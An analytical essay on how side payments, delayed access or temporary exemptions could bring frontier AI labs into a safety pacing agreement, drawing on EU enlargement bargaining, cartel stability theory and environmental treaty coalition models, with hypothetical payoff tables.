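# Side payments to AI labs that would lose competitive position under a safety agreement

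## What a side payment must do, and which labs would need one

A side payment is anything of value that a party receives so that it will join an agreement it would otherwise refuse. It can be money, equity, computing power, technology or a slower timetable for complying with the rules. The parties here are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The agreement is a pacing agreement. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies thinking of joining one, defines it as a set of coordinated commitments among frontier labs to slow the growth of capabilities until safety research catches up. A law that slowed every lab in the same way would have much the same effect, and also counts as a pacing agreement.

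A safety agreement can make its members better off in total but leave one lab worse off than it would be with no agreement, and that lab can refuse to join. If it is one of the strongest labs, its refusal may prevent the agreement, because the others are unlikely to slow down if it doesn't. The labs that would gain therefore have a reason to pay it to join.

The question became a practical one in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September. Despite this pressure, Anthropic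 later delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for other labs, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the usual diagnosis. In a prisoner's dilemma, both parties would do better if both held back than if both raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) analysed the problem in similar terms seven years earlier in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, when all three worked at OpenAI. They supposed that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, and they named five things that help such companies cooperate: trust, large shared gains from cooperation, small losses for a company that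 holds back when others don't, small gains from cheating, and large shared losses if everybody cheats.

Trust and inspection do much to solve a prisoner's dilemma, but they will not persuade a lab to join a safety agreement if it would lose even when every other lab kept its word. Such a lab prefers the race to the agreement. It will join if somebody improves the terms or a government compels it. However, a law binds only the labs within its jurisdiction, and a lab that expects to lose from a law will lobby against it.

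### Labs that could lose

The leader, the lab with the most capable models, would lose some of its advantage if it slowed down while the rest caught up. Askell and colleagues explain that a company that reaches the market first can keep its product superior through patents or secrecy, make it costly for customers to switch, and get scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, quotes his estimate for one such case: by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company has an interest in advertising its sacrifices. But the same post quotes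 the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, which warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. OpenAI also reported a "real competitive cost" from pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, as paraphrased in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. So the leader's loss is probably real, but anybody drawing up a side payment would need a sum of money, which Amodei's estimate doesn't provide.

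The sum might be modest. Askell and colleagues concede that arriving late is often an advantage, because a latecomer can learn from the front-runner's research, knows more about the market and faces settled regulation. They also doubt that the race has an end; companies may just keep trying to stay ahead of each other. In such a race, the size of the lead matters a great deal. A lab that is a year ahead would lose little from a delay of a few weeks, but a lab that is one month ahead might lose its lead.

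The danger for a follower, a lab behind the leader, is that the agreement will keep it behind. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and other labs will struggle to catch up. He quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's pacing plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. This political language expresses an ordinary commercial complaint. A lab that expected to catch up gives up that prospect when it signs, while a lab with no such prospect gives up very little.

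Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If that were true of every lab, none would need a side payment. It may well be true of the leader, but it cannot be true of every lab at once, at least where advantage means being ahead of another lab, because a follower cannot take the lead while the leader keeps it.

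Other labs could lose because obeying the rules costs them more. Careful development requires spending on testing, data collection and curation, and research into a system's effects on society, and much of that spending is no lower for a smaller company. According to Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Amodei's September plan would place teams of outside evaluators inside each lab, with offices, access badges and company laptops. This would be a very small burden for a lab with thousands of employees. Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the burden on smaller companies that are not at the frontier, according to an article in Lawfare, but this does not help a small company that is.

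A developer of open-weight models has a different difficulty, because it publishes the numerical parameters of its models for anyone to download and run. It can't then recall a model or control how people use it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei's November proposal would let public agencies or licensed third parties block the deployment of a model. A company that sells access through its own servers could respond by adding safeguards and trying again. Many of those safeguards work only on a server the company controls, so an open-weight developer might have to stop publishing its best models and give up its way of doing business. Axios reports that open-weight models from China are closing the gap with the American frontier and carrying advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. The other labs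 therefore have reason to care whether open-weight developers join, since an agreement without them would be less useful to everyone in it.

One company can fit several of these descriptions. A small Chinese lab that publishes its weights and trails the leader by a few months fits three.

### How the form of the limit decides who loses

"Slowing down" can mean several things, and the choice among them moves the loss from one lab to another.

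Suppose the labs agree on a common ceiling, a level of capability that no model may exceed for the time being. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed something similar: limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits would rise as confidence in safety methods grew and as people's own capabilities increased, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Under a ceiling, the leader stops first and the followers continue until they catch up, so the leader loses competitive position to them. How much it loses depends on how long the ceiling stays in place. If the leader can show adequate safeguards within a month and move on, it loses a month, but if the ceiling holds for two years, its lead may be gone.

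How capability is measured also matters. OpenAI would measure it partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab that is strong in those techniques could therefore stay under a limit that stops an equally capable rival.

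A common speed limit, by contrast, hurts the follower that had been gaining ground, because the distances between labs stay roughly the same if every lab may advance only at a certain rate. Amodei presented this as a benefit when he wrote about rival states. In a passage quoted by Boston 25 News, he argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compared this to the Cold War treaties that capped numbers of missiles, a comparison that will appeal most to those content with their current position.

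Amodei's version of a speed limit for companies is a waiting period during which a lab may not use a new frontier model to help build the next one. He recommended 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted 14. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The result comes from a single model of a process that nobody has observed. If it is roughly right, the labs that wait lose little, but the others would be paying for little extra safety.

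The wording of a waiting period can also affect who has to wait. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's own rule covers models that advance the frontier. If an agreement copied that wording, a follower whose models had not yet reached the frontier would not have to wait, and the rule would restrict the leader much as a ceiling does.

Under a release delay, a lab may train any model it likes but must wait before releasing it to customers. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, leaned toward this approach in September, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If the delay is equally long for everyone, models reach the market in the same order as before. The loss then falls more heavily on labs that depend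 on selling their newest model than on a lab whose parent company has other large businesses. The leader can still use its unreleased model in its own research and may pull further ahead. A release delay is the worst of these designs for the open-weight developer, because releasing models is its main activity.

Nobody can therefore list the labs that need compensation until the labs have settled the terms of the agreement. The labs can also sometimes avoid a payment by choosing a different limit, or by combining two limits so that the losses partly offset each other.

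### The participation condition

How much must a losing lab receive? That depends on its outside option, which is what it gets if it does not join. The simplest outside option is that there is no agreement and the race goes on, and the calculation here takes that as its zero point. (A lab may do better still if the others go ahead without it and it enjoys the benefits of their restraint, in which case its price goes up.)

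Let *g*ᵢ be the gain to lab *i* from the agreement before any money changes hands. It includes the change in the lab's business and whatever the lab would pay for a lower risk of disaster, and it can be negative. Let *t*ᵢ be the side payment that the lab receives, with a minus sign if it pays. An agreement that the labs finance among themselves has to satisfy two conditions:

*g*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every lab *i*

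*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ ≤ 0

The upper line is the participation condition, which requires that no lab be worse off inside the agreement, payments included, than outside it. The lower line requires that the labs together receive no more than they pay in. If all *n* participation conditions hold, the labs' total gains plus total payments must be at least zero. Total payments are zero or less, so total gains, net of losses, must be zero or more. This net total is the surplus, *S*. If *S* is negative, no scheme of payments among the labs can satisfy every participation condition.

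If the surplus is zero or more and gains are transferable, some scheme of payments will always leave every lab no worse off. A gain is transferable if its holder can pass it to another party at little loss, as with cash. Setting each payment at *t*ᵢ = *S*/*n* − *g*ᵢ makes the payments sum to zero and gives every lab an equal share of the surplus. Transferability is a strong condition, because one lab cannot hand a lower risk of disaster to another.

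In a hypothetical example, four labs consider a common ceiling. A is the leader, B and C are followers that would catch up, and D develops open-weight models. Each lab values the lower risk of disaster at $12 billion. The figures are not estimates for real companies.

| Lab | Change in business | Value of lower risk | Net gain before payment | Side payment | Net gain after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
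| A | −30 | +12 | −18 | +18 | 0 |
| B | +5 | +12 | +17 | −8 | +9 |
| C | +10 | +12 | +22 | −10 | +12 |
| D | −10 | +12 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | −25 | +48 | +23 | 0 | +23 |

Without a payment, A refuses the agreement because it would be 18 billion worse off. B and C would gain 39 billion between them, so they can pay A 18 billion and keep 21 billion. A would then be exactly as well off as with no agreement. If B and C each pay one billion more, all four labs gain.

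D loses 10 in business but needs no payment, because it values the lower risk at more than 10. So a commercial loss alone does not show that a lab must be paid to join. But D could still use its loss to ask for compensation by pretending to care less about disaster than it does, since no one else can observe how much it values safety.

Together, the four businesses lose 25. The agreement is worth having only because the labs value safety at 48, and the surplus rises or falls with that valuation. Even the payment of 18 to A depends on it, because B and C earn only 15 more under the agreement and must take the other 3 from money they already have.

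The condition also does not fix the size of the payment. A will accept 18 or more, and the other three could pay up to 41 before one of them preferred to walk away. Bargaining would determine the amount within that range.

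## The European Union enlargement model, its test on accession data, and its use for AI labs

The European Union cannot admit a new member unless every existing member agrees. They must unanimously agree to take up the application, settle the terms of entry, and ratify the result. Some members usually have a reason to refuse. A poor newcomer may draw away subsidies that they now receive, and its farmers, fishing crews or job-seekers may compete with theirs. Yet the Union has grown from six members in 1957 to 27.

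In *Conflict, Negotiation and European Union Enlargement* (2009), the political scientist Christina Schneider asks why members that expected to lose from an enlargement did not veto it, even if the members gained in total, as she argues they did each time. She concludes that governments bargained over the terms of entry until the losers had received enough to let the newcomer in. A lab that would lose from a pacing agreement poses much the same problem.

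One veto that did hold was French president Charles de Gaulle's rejection of Britain's application in January 1963. All the other members strongly criticized it, but Britain had to wait another ten years. Britain wanted Commonwealth producers to have access to the common market, and French farmers stood to lose from that. De Gaulle also feared that British entry would undermine French dominance in Europe. A subsidy or a slower timetable might have satisfied the farmers, but neither would have preserved France's dominance. A lab that fears losing its lead may be just as hard to compensate.

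### How the bargaining works

*EU enlargements and transitional periods* (Schneider 2008) divides the parties to the negotiations into the candidate, the "relative winners" among existing members and the "relative losers" among them. A relative loser may still gain a little from enlargement. In that case it meets the participation condition without a payment, but it can still use its veto to ask for one.

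The bargaining begins once the members have worked out how a candidate's entry would affect them. The relative losers threaten to withhold their agreement until the terms improve. Schneider considers this threat credible because they can, at least in theory, delay a decision forever. The relative winners want the candidate in and have no reason to demand anything from it. They and the candidate then decide who will compensate the losers, and in what form. If the losers accept the offer, all the members vote for accession, and otherwise the talks stall.

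The candidate can compensate members that expect to lose by accepting temporary limits on its rights after accession, which Schneider calls discriminatory membership. Spain did this in the 1980s. It had 17,000 fishing boats, more than all the existing members combined. France and Ireland feared for their own fleets and asked for limits on Spain's catch for at least ten years. French and Irish patrol boats fired on Spanish trawlers that were fishing illegally, and Spanish fishermen burned foreign lorries. Spain rejected a transitional arrangement in 1984 but later agreed to stay partly outside the common fisheries policy for seven to ten years. By giving up some of its gain, Spain offset part of the loss that France and Ireland expected.

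The relative winners can also pay the losers. Greece, which had joined in 1981, expected Spain and Portugal to take a large share of the Union's regional aid, and it withheld its approval. Germany was already the largest exporter to both candidates and expected to gain from their entry. It agreed to contribute more to the common budget to fund new programmes for the Mediterranean members, and fixed rules for dividing the funds gave Greece a disproportionate share. The Union therefore used both methods in the same round of enlargement, for different losers.

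Temporary restrictions on a new member's rights have an advantage over permanent ones. Governments care more about the next few years than about the distant future, so an existing member that loses from enlargement values even a temporary restriction highly, and the new member still gets full rights eventually.

When is there enough to go round? Schneider, in her own summary of the book, says that the overall gains must be large enough for redistribution to compensate the losers. In a simplified notation, which is not hers, let *L* be the total loss of the members that lose, *G* the total gain of the members that gain, and *g* what the candidate would gain from full membership. Let λ be the share of what the candidate gives up that actually reaches the losers. Enlargement can then leave nobody worse off if

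*L* ≤ *G* + λ*g*

The winners can pay at most *G* before they would rather not admit the candidate, and the candidate can give up rights worth at most *g* before it would rather stay out. If λ is 1, no value is lost, and the condition requires only that the surplus not be negative. But λ will often be below 1, since French crews, for example, may not catch all the fish that Spanish boats leave in the sea.

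If the candidate and the winners could together provide more than enough compensation, bargaining power decides how much each provides. A candidate that the winners badly want can refuse harsh restrictions and leave the winners to pay. Poland was by far the largest of the countries negotiating to join in 2004. The think tank CER judged that Poland's size let it take a much tougher stance than the smaller applicants could, and Poland was to get about half of the money allocated to the new members.

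The 2004 candidates were in a weak position as a group, however. Drawing on interviews with Hungarian and Czech officials who took part in the talks, Ellison (2005) explains in *Divide and Conquer* that the candidates had no vote on the terms, negotiated separately with the European Commission, and competed for a place in the first group. A country that held out for better terms risked being left out while its neighbours joined, which would have been worse for it than no enlargement at all. Founders of a lab agreement could use the same tactic by negotiating with outside labs one at a time, provided that membership offered something a lab would hate to see its rivals have.

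### The accession data

Schneider (2007), in *Enlargement Processes and Distributional Conflicts*, tested the argument on the negotiations and outcomes of all five enlargement rounds up to 2004. She used a probit analysis, which estimates how different factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a newcomer entered with restricted rights. Newcomers tended to enter with restricted rights when their entry caused a conflict over who would gain and who would lose. The candidate's bargaining power and the availability of other forms of compensation also influenced the result, as one would expect if restricted rights are one form of compensation among several.

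Pluemper and Schneider (2007), in *Discriminatory EU Membership and the Redistribution of Enlargement Gains*, found that a member was more likely to suffer from enlargement if it profited from the Union's transfers, or if it was relatively close to an applicant with much higher unemployment. Using data from all the enlargement rounds up to 2004, they also found that when conflicts over such losses arose, members were more likely to demand restrictions, and members and candidates were more likely to agree on a period for phasing in rights. Having both results helps the theory, because phase-in periods alone might reflect only caution about new members, and the theory also requires somebody to ask for them.

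The limits on free movement of workers after 2004 partly fit this pattern. German and Austrian workers feared that cheap labour from the east would disrupt their job markets, and the German government, facing an election, insisted on a solution before the talks could continue. The resulting terms let existing members restrict the entry of workers from the new member states until 2011, according to bpb's *Die EU-Osterweiterung und die Arbeitnehmerfreizügigkeit*. The second phase of restrictions ran from 2006 to 2009. In a 2008 resolution, *Begleitmaßnahmen für die zweite Phase der Übergangsfristen zur Arbeitnehmerfreizügigkeit*, the German trade union federation DGB called on the government to seek an extension to 2011 unless it took other protective measures in time. Germany kept its restrictions, in the form of work permits and administrative procedures, until May 2011 (Knogler 2011, *Öffnung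 der Arbeitsmärkte zum 1. Mai 2011*).

Germany and Austria bordered much poorer applicants, as Pluemper and Schneider's result would suggest. But bpb reports that seven other existing members also closed their labour markets during the first phase. Only Germany, Austria and Italy had a land border with any of the central and eastern European newcomers, so most of the countries that used the restriction were not neighbours. Once the treaty contained a concession for the most worried members, others could use it too. The newcomers may therefore have conceded more than was necessary to prevent a veto.

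The restriction ended on time. Schimmelfennig and Tekin (2023) list the expiry of the exemptions from the eastern enlargement among the reasons members' rights and duties have become more uniform. But the restriction's effects may have lasted longer. Schäfer (2011), in *Migrations- und Arbeitsmarktwirkungen der Arbeitnehmerfreizügigkeit*, pointed out that the existing members had opened their labour markets at different times and that this could have permanently redirected migration. Workers who have settled in one country do not necessarily move when another opens.

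The two statistical studies are good evidence that members ask for compensation and get it, but weaker evidence that they needed it to approve enlargement. The studies cover only five rounds, and candidates in the same round faced the same members at the same time, so the ten accessions in 2004 are not ten independent tests. A restriction can also have a purpose other than compensation. Schimmelfennig notes that the Union routinely keeps new members out of the euro and the Schengen area of open borders at first, and a country may not be ready for either. Most important, the data can show that restrictions accompany conflict, but not that enlargement would have failed without them. A government that would have voted yes anyway has an incentive to claim otherwise.

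It is also hard to be sure that every party gained. Schneider mentions that the economies of the eastern enlargement countries grew by about 3.8% a year between 1997 and 2005, but these countries joined only in 2004, so most of that growth came before membership. Ellison questions whether the new members gained on balance, given the costs of adopting the Union's rules and the lower farm and regional payments they received. He concedes that they valued benefits outside this calculation, including a guarantee of democracy and the prospect of living anywhere in Europe.

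### Did norms do the work instead?

Many scholars of the Union would say that this account overstates the role of self-interest. Frank Schimmelfennig argued in the early 2000s that the eastern enlargement happened because of shared values and the promises that went with them. Western governments had long spoken of a united Europe open to countries that shared its values. When such countries asked to join, the governments that wanted enlargement could hold the reluctant ones to those promises, which he called rhetorical entrapment. On this view, the reluctant governments did not have to be paid to agree, because refusing would have contradicted their public statements.

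Schneider agrees with Schimmelfennig that enlargement usually causes conflicts over gains and losses. But she thinks self-interest can explain the outcome, because governments could change the costs and benefits that his argument treats as fixed by negotiating over them. Ellison adds that shared values cannot explain the shape of the treaty, because a treaty motivated by solidarity would not have given the new members so much less from the farm and regional funds than the old ones.

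Klein, a political scientist at the University of Konstanz, describes the members as torn between keeping the cost of enlargement down and meeting their obligations to countries with which they share an identity. That seems right, and it is compatible with both explanations. A sense of obligation may have made it hard to refuse a candidate outright, while bargaining settled what the candidate would get. But the reluctant members did extract concessions, which they could not have done if refusal had been unthinkable, because no one would have believed their threat of a veto. Schimmelfennig himself later praised Schneider's book, in an endorsement on Schneider's website, for adding "a missing piece" to the enlargement puzzle.

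AI companies have also made public promises. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, so any of them would find it embarrassing to reject a reasonable agreement. That probably reduces the side payments they would require to consent, but the European record suggests they would still require some.

### A newcomer that pays with delayed access

In most of Schneider's cases, the compensated party is already a member, and the newcomer provides at least part of the compensation. The nearest equivalent among AI labs would be a group that has signed a pacing agreement and pooled some computing power for its members' research. Another lab wants to join, but one of the founding members sells similar products to similar customers and doesn't want to help a competitor.

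In a hypothetical five-year example, access to the pool is worth $5 billion a year to the newcomer and costs its closest rival $3 billion a year in lost business. The limits on development cost the newcomer $1 billion a year, net of the value it places on safety. Having the newcomer under those limits is worth $2 billion a year to each of the two founders, the rival and one other. With full access from the first day, the newcomer gains $20 billion over the five years and the other founder gains $10 billion, but the rival loses $5 billion and uses its veto.

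Each year of delayed access reduces the newcomer's gain by 5 and the rival's loss by 3, so λ is 0.6. The rival needs a delay of at least 20 months, and the newcomer would accept up to four years. The table compares a two-year delay with two ways of paying in cash.

| Terms of entry (billions of dollars over five years) | Newcomer | Closest rival | Other founder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access at once | +20 | −5 | +10 | +25 |
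| Access after two years | +10 | +1 | +10 | +21 |
| Full access; other founder pays the rival 6 | +20 | +1 | +4 | +25 |
| Full access; newcomer pays the rival 6 | +14 | +1 | +10 | +25 |

The delay works, but it wastes 4 billion. If the newcomer has the money, it should offer cash instead, which saves it the 4 billion at no cost to anyone else. Delayed access makes sense for a lab that is short of cash, as many candidates for the Union were. It also makes sense if the rival cares more about its position than its income, because money would not stop the newcomer from overtaking it.

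Bargaining power matters here as it did with Poland. If a newcomer can rent nearly as much computing power elsewhere, it gains less from the pool and will accept only a shorter delay, although the rival then has less to lose from admitting it. If the other founder badly wants the newcomer to be bound by the limits, the newcomer can insist on full access and leave that founder to pay.

The founders could restrict votes instead of computing power. IntelliNews' *The EU's enlargement dilemma* reports a proposal to suspend new members' right to block foreign policy decisions for a probationary period after they join. Similarly, a new lab might have no vote at first on when members may raise a capability limit. This would do little harm to the new lab's business, but it would also do little for a rival with a commercial complaint. Critics of the European proposal warn of a two-tier Union in which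 newer members remain subordinate, and a Chinese lab might make the same criticism of an agreement founded by American companies.

The restriction on a newcomer could end on a fixed date or when the newcomer meets a standard. Schimmelfennig's *'Differentiated membership' would overcome the EU’s enlargement dilemma* argues for admitting committed candidates quickly and making full rights conditional on the progress of their institutions. For labs, such a condition could encourage a newcomer to improve its safety practices. But somebody must judge whether the newcomer has met the standard, and its closest rival would benefit if the answer were no. A newcomer would therefore be wise to ask for a fixed date, like the one that ended the EU's limits on workers from new member states, which no existing member could extend on its own, however hard its unions pressed.

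### A reluctant lab with lighter duties

The lab that matters most to a pacing agreement, which might be the leader or a developer of open-weight models, may not want to join. Delayed rights would only make joining less attractive, so the founders have to compensate the lab instead, for example by exempting it from some duties for a fixed period. According to Klein, the Union has used both approaches, sometimes withholding benefits from new members and sometimes excusing them from obligations.

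In another five-year example, full duties would cost the reluctant lab $4 billion a year, and it values the rest of the agreement at $2 billion a year, so it would lose $10 billion over the five years by joining without an exemption. The founders together gain $3 billion in each year that the lab obeys the full rules and lose $1 billion in each year that it is exempt, because it gains ground on them while they hold back. The lab will join if the exemption lasts at least two and a half years, and the founders will accept an exemption of up to three years and nine months. A three-year exemption leaves the lab $2 billion better off and the founders $3 billion better off.

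This result depends on the founders' gains arriving evenly. If their whole gain of 15 came from the lab's restraint during the first three years, because those were the dangerous ones, they would lose 3 and gain nothing under a three-year exemption. An exemption from a limit on AI capabilities may defeat the purpose of a pacing agreement, especially if the exempt lab has the most capable models, whereas an exemption from fishing or labour rules does not threaten the purpose of the European Union.

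The length of temporary terms also matters more for AI labs. Seven years is a short restriction in a union whose members expect it to last indefinitely. In AI, where labs count their proposed waiting periods in days, a three-year exemption could outlast the race. Schneider's argument that temporary terms are a small burden in the long run depends on the parties having a long time afterward to enjoy the full agreement.

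The founders could reduce the problem by holding the lab to the limit on capabilities from the start, while excusing it from contributing to the cost of outside evaluators or giving it longer to adopt common reporting standards. Such an exemption is close to a cash payment. It would probably be too small to compensate a leading lab with billions at stake, so the founders would have to add money.

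Other labs would ask for the same terms. After the 2004 enlargement, several countries with no poor neighbour used a rule that Germany and Austria had pressed for to keep their labour markets closed to workers from the new member states. A founding member of the agreement that sees a reluctant lab rewarded may claim to be reluctant too. An exemption tied to a measurable loss, such as the loss of a published open-weight product line, would be harder for other labs to claim than one offered to any lab that hesitates.

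### What a lab agreement would lack

Candidates accept poor terms from the Union because membership gives them a valuable club good, a benefit that members share and can withhold from outsiders. Even the Union does not withhold all of it. Schimmelfennig notes that Norway and Iceland take part in the internal market, and Turkey in the customs union, without being members. A lab agreement would have less to withhold, because its main benefit is a lower risk of disaster, which labs outside the agreement would also enjoy. Shared computing power or early access to other members' safety research could serve as club goods, but the founders would have to create them and make them better than what a well-funded lab can buy or build for itself.

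The veto would also work differently in a lab agreement. In the Union, existing members hold the veto, and it gives bargaining power to those that would lose from enlargement. Founders of a lab agreement could write a similar rule, but they would be foolish to do so if they wanted every dangerous developer under the limits, because it would let one founder keep a competitor out. A lab that is reluctant to join has no formal veto. The leader or a close follower may have one in practice, but the other labs can ignore a refusal from one that is two years behind. The model therefore predicts large payments to a few strong labs and very little for the rest, whatever their losses.

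The Union also has a court that can hold members to the treaty and a common budget through which they can pay one another, and both made promises easier to believe. Spain could accept seven to ten years of restrictions because it had good reason to expect full rights afterwards, and Greece could rely on the budget's rules to deliver its share of the new programmes. Labs have no common budget, but they could sign contracts, and a court could order one American company to pay another. Enforcing a promise between an American lab and a Chinese one would be much harder, as would getting a court to decide whether a lab had slowed down. An escrow account, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they promised, would help secure the payment but would not help measure how much a lab had slowed down.

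Most of the gains and losses from enlargement were in trade, wages, subsidies and fish catches. Governments argued over the numbers, and Schneider says they exaggerated some of them. But a larger contribution from Germany could make up for lost regional aid in Greece because both were money. If the founders' gain of $3 billion a year in the second example were entirely a lower risk of disaster, they would have to pay the reluctant lab from other funds or give up some of their own market position to it.

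Both EU member states and labs in a safety agreement can threaten to leave. The Lisbon Treaty gave member states an explicit right of withdrawal, and *A game theoretic reflection on different decision processes in the EU* (Lechner and Ohr, 2008) examined whether a state outvoted by the majority could use that right to demand compensation. A state that leaves loses privileged access to its main markets, so it would harm itself by carrying out the threat. A lab could leave a voluntary agreement and lose little, and it would still benefit from the restraint of the labs that stayed. A single payment at signing would give it no reason to stay, so the founders would have to spread the money over the life of the agreement and stop paying if the lab left.

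## Treaty coalition models: payment must also beat the gain from staying out

In the four-lab example, the leader, A, would lose $18 billion by joining the agreement, so a payment of that amount was enough to bring it in. That calculation assumed that all the labs would keep racing if A refused. If the others would slow down without A, however, A could free-ride by staying out, extending its lead while still benefiting from the lower risk that their restraint brings. A would then need a larger payment to join. Even if the agreement produces a large surplus compared with the race, that surplus may be too small to cover the payment.

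Economists have studied this problem mainly for environmental treaties, because a country that refuses to sign still benefits when its neighbours cut their emissions. The theory they use comes from work on cartels.

### Stable coalitions

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, modelled an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price without holding anything back. Everybody earns more than under open competition, but the outsiders always earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same thing about mergers in 1950. Their promoter, he wrote, can expect from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

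A firm may still stay in such a cartel, because the price would fall if it left. Let *P*(*k*) be the profit of each member of a cartel of *k* firms, and *Q*(*k*) the profit of each firm outside it. The cartel is stable if

*P*(*k*) ≥ *Q*(*k* − 1)  (no member gains by leaving)

*Q*(*k*) ≥ *P*(*k* + 1)  (no outsider gains by joining)

With a finite number of firms, a stable cartel always exists. If a cartel starts with one firm and adds others for as long as an outsider would gain by joining, it eventually reaches a size at which no outsider wants to join. No member wants to leave either, because the last firm to join gained by doing so.

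The stable cartel may be very small. In an example from d'Aspremont and colleagues, it has three members whenever there are at least four firms. Applied to ten firms, with the profit under open competition set at 100, their example gives each member 102.3 and each outsider 104.7. No member leaves, because its profit would fall to 102.0, and no outsider joins, because as a fourth member it would earn only 104.2.

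### Why payments among identical members fail

In a 1993 paper on pollution treaties, reprinted in the Italian research foundation FEEM's *Coalitions and Networks*, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco asked whether a treaty's members could pay more outsiders to join. They considered identical countries that first decide whether to join and then choose their emissions, with the members choosing jointly. They proved that payments financed by the members cannot enlarge a stable coalition unless some of the countries have committed to cooperate.

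*Members, Joiners, Free-Riders, Supporters* (Ansink and Withagen, 2016) illustrates the reason with a numerical example. Fifty identical countries each benefit in proportion to the group's total effort to cut emissions, and each country's cost rises with the square of its own effort. The stable coalition again has three members, who each get a payoff of 51.5, while each outsider gets 55.5. If a fourth country joined, each member would get 54, so the fourth country does better by staying out.

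The newcomer would therefore lose 1.5 by joining, while the three original members would gain 7.5 between them. They can easily pay it 1.5, which leaves each of them with 53.5. But any one of them could then get 55.5 by leaving while the other three carry on. Paying the newcomer to join slightly increases the original members' existing incentive to leave.

There is a general test for whether payments can hold a coalition together. Let *v* be the total payoff of its *k* members, and let *o*ᵢ be what member *i* would get if it left alone and the rest carried on. Some division of the total will keep everyone in if

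*v* ≥ *o*₁ + *o*₂ + … + *o*ₖ

When the condition holds, the coalition can give each member its *o*ᵢ and share out whatever remains. When it fails, every division gives at least one member less than it could get by leaving. In the example, the four members get 216 in total, but each could get 55.5 by leaving, which makes 222, and moving money among them cannot make up the difference of 6. If all the members are identical, payments among them never help, because the condition is then *P*(*k*) ≥ *Q*(*k* − 1), the same as for a coalition without payments.

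### Commitment and outside money

Carraro and Siniscalco's solution is for some countries to commit to cooperating even when they would gain by leaving. Under their 1993 formulas, three committed founders in the fifty-country example could pay three more countries to join, for a coalition of six. The coalition could grow to include all fifty if every newcomer also committed on joining. Otherwise, at least 30 countries would have to commit at the start for all fifty to join.

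Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that this result follows almost trivially from the assumption, because free-riding would not have been a problem if countries could simply commit to cooperate. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it leaves open whether real parties can commit. A lab could sign a contract with heavy penalties for leaving, or deposit money that it would forfeit if it left. Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1993), in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, supposed that the countries able to commit are those that care most about the environment, and examined when they could pay the others to join. The equivalent here would be the labs that care most about safety. Anthropic's decision to delay training on its own suggests that a lab will sometimes accept a competitive loss, but that is a much weaker commitment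 than promising to keep slowing down and paying others whatever competitors do.

The missing money could also come from outside the coalition. In the fifty-country example, when the coalition grows from three members to four, each remaining outsider's payoff rises by 6, from 55.5 to 61.5. The four-member coalition was short by exactly 6, so a single outsider could pay for the enlargement and be no worse off. Ansink and Withagen call such a payer a supporter. In the largest coalition they found, 33 supporters finance ten additional members, bringing the membership to 13. The total payoff of all fifty countries rises from 2,763 to 9,183, though full cooperation would give 62,500. Ansink and Withagen have to assume that countries that take the money then make the effort they promised.

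A pacing agreement could have supporters too. A government with no frontier lab of its own has nothing to slow down, but its citizens would benefit from a lower risk of disaster. It could put money into a fund that pays labs for each period they remain in the agreement.

### When the prospect of payment keeps parties out

The members of an agreement might also pay outsiders to show restraint without requiring them to sign. Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement*, showed that this option can reduce the number of countries that sign, and can even leave total emissions higher than if payments were impossible, although no country has to accept a payment that leaves it worse off.

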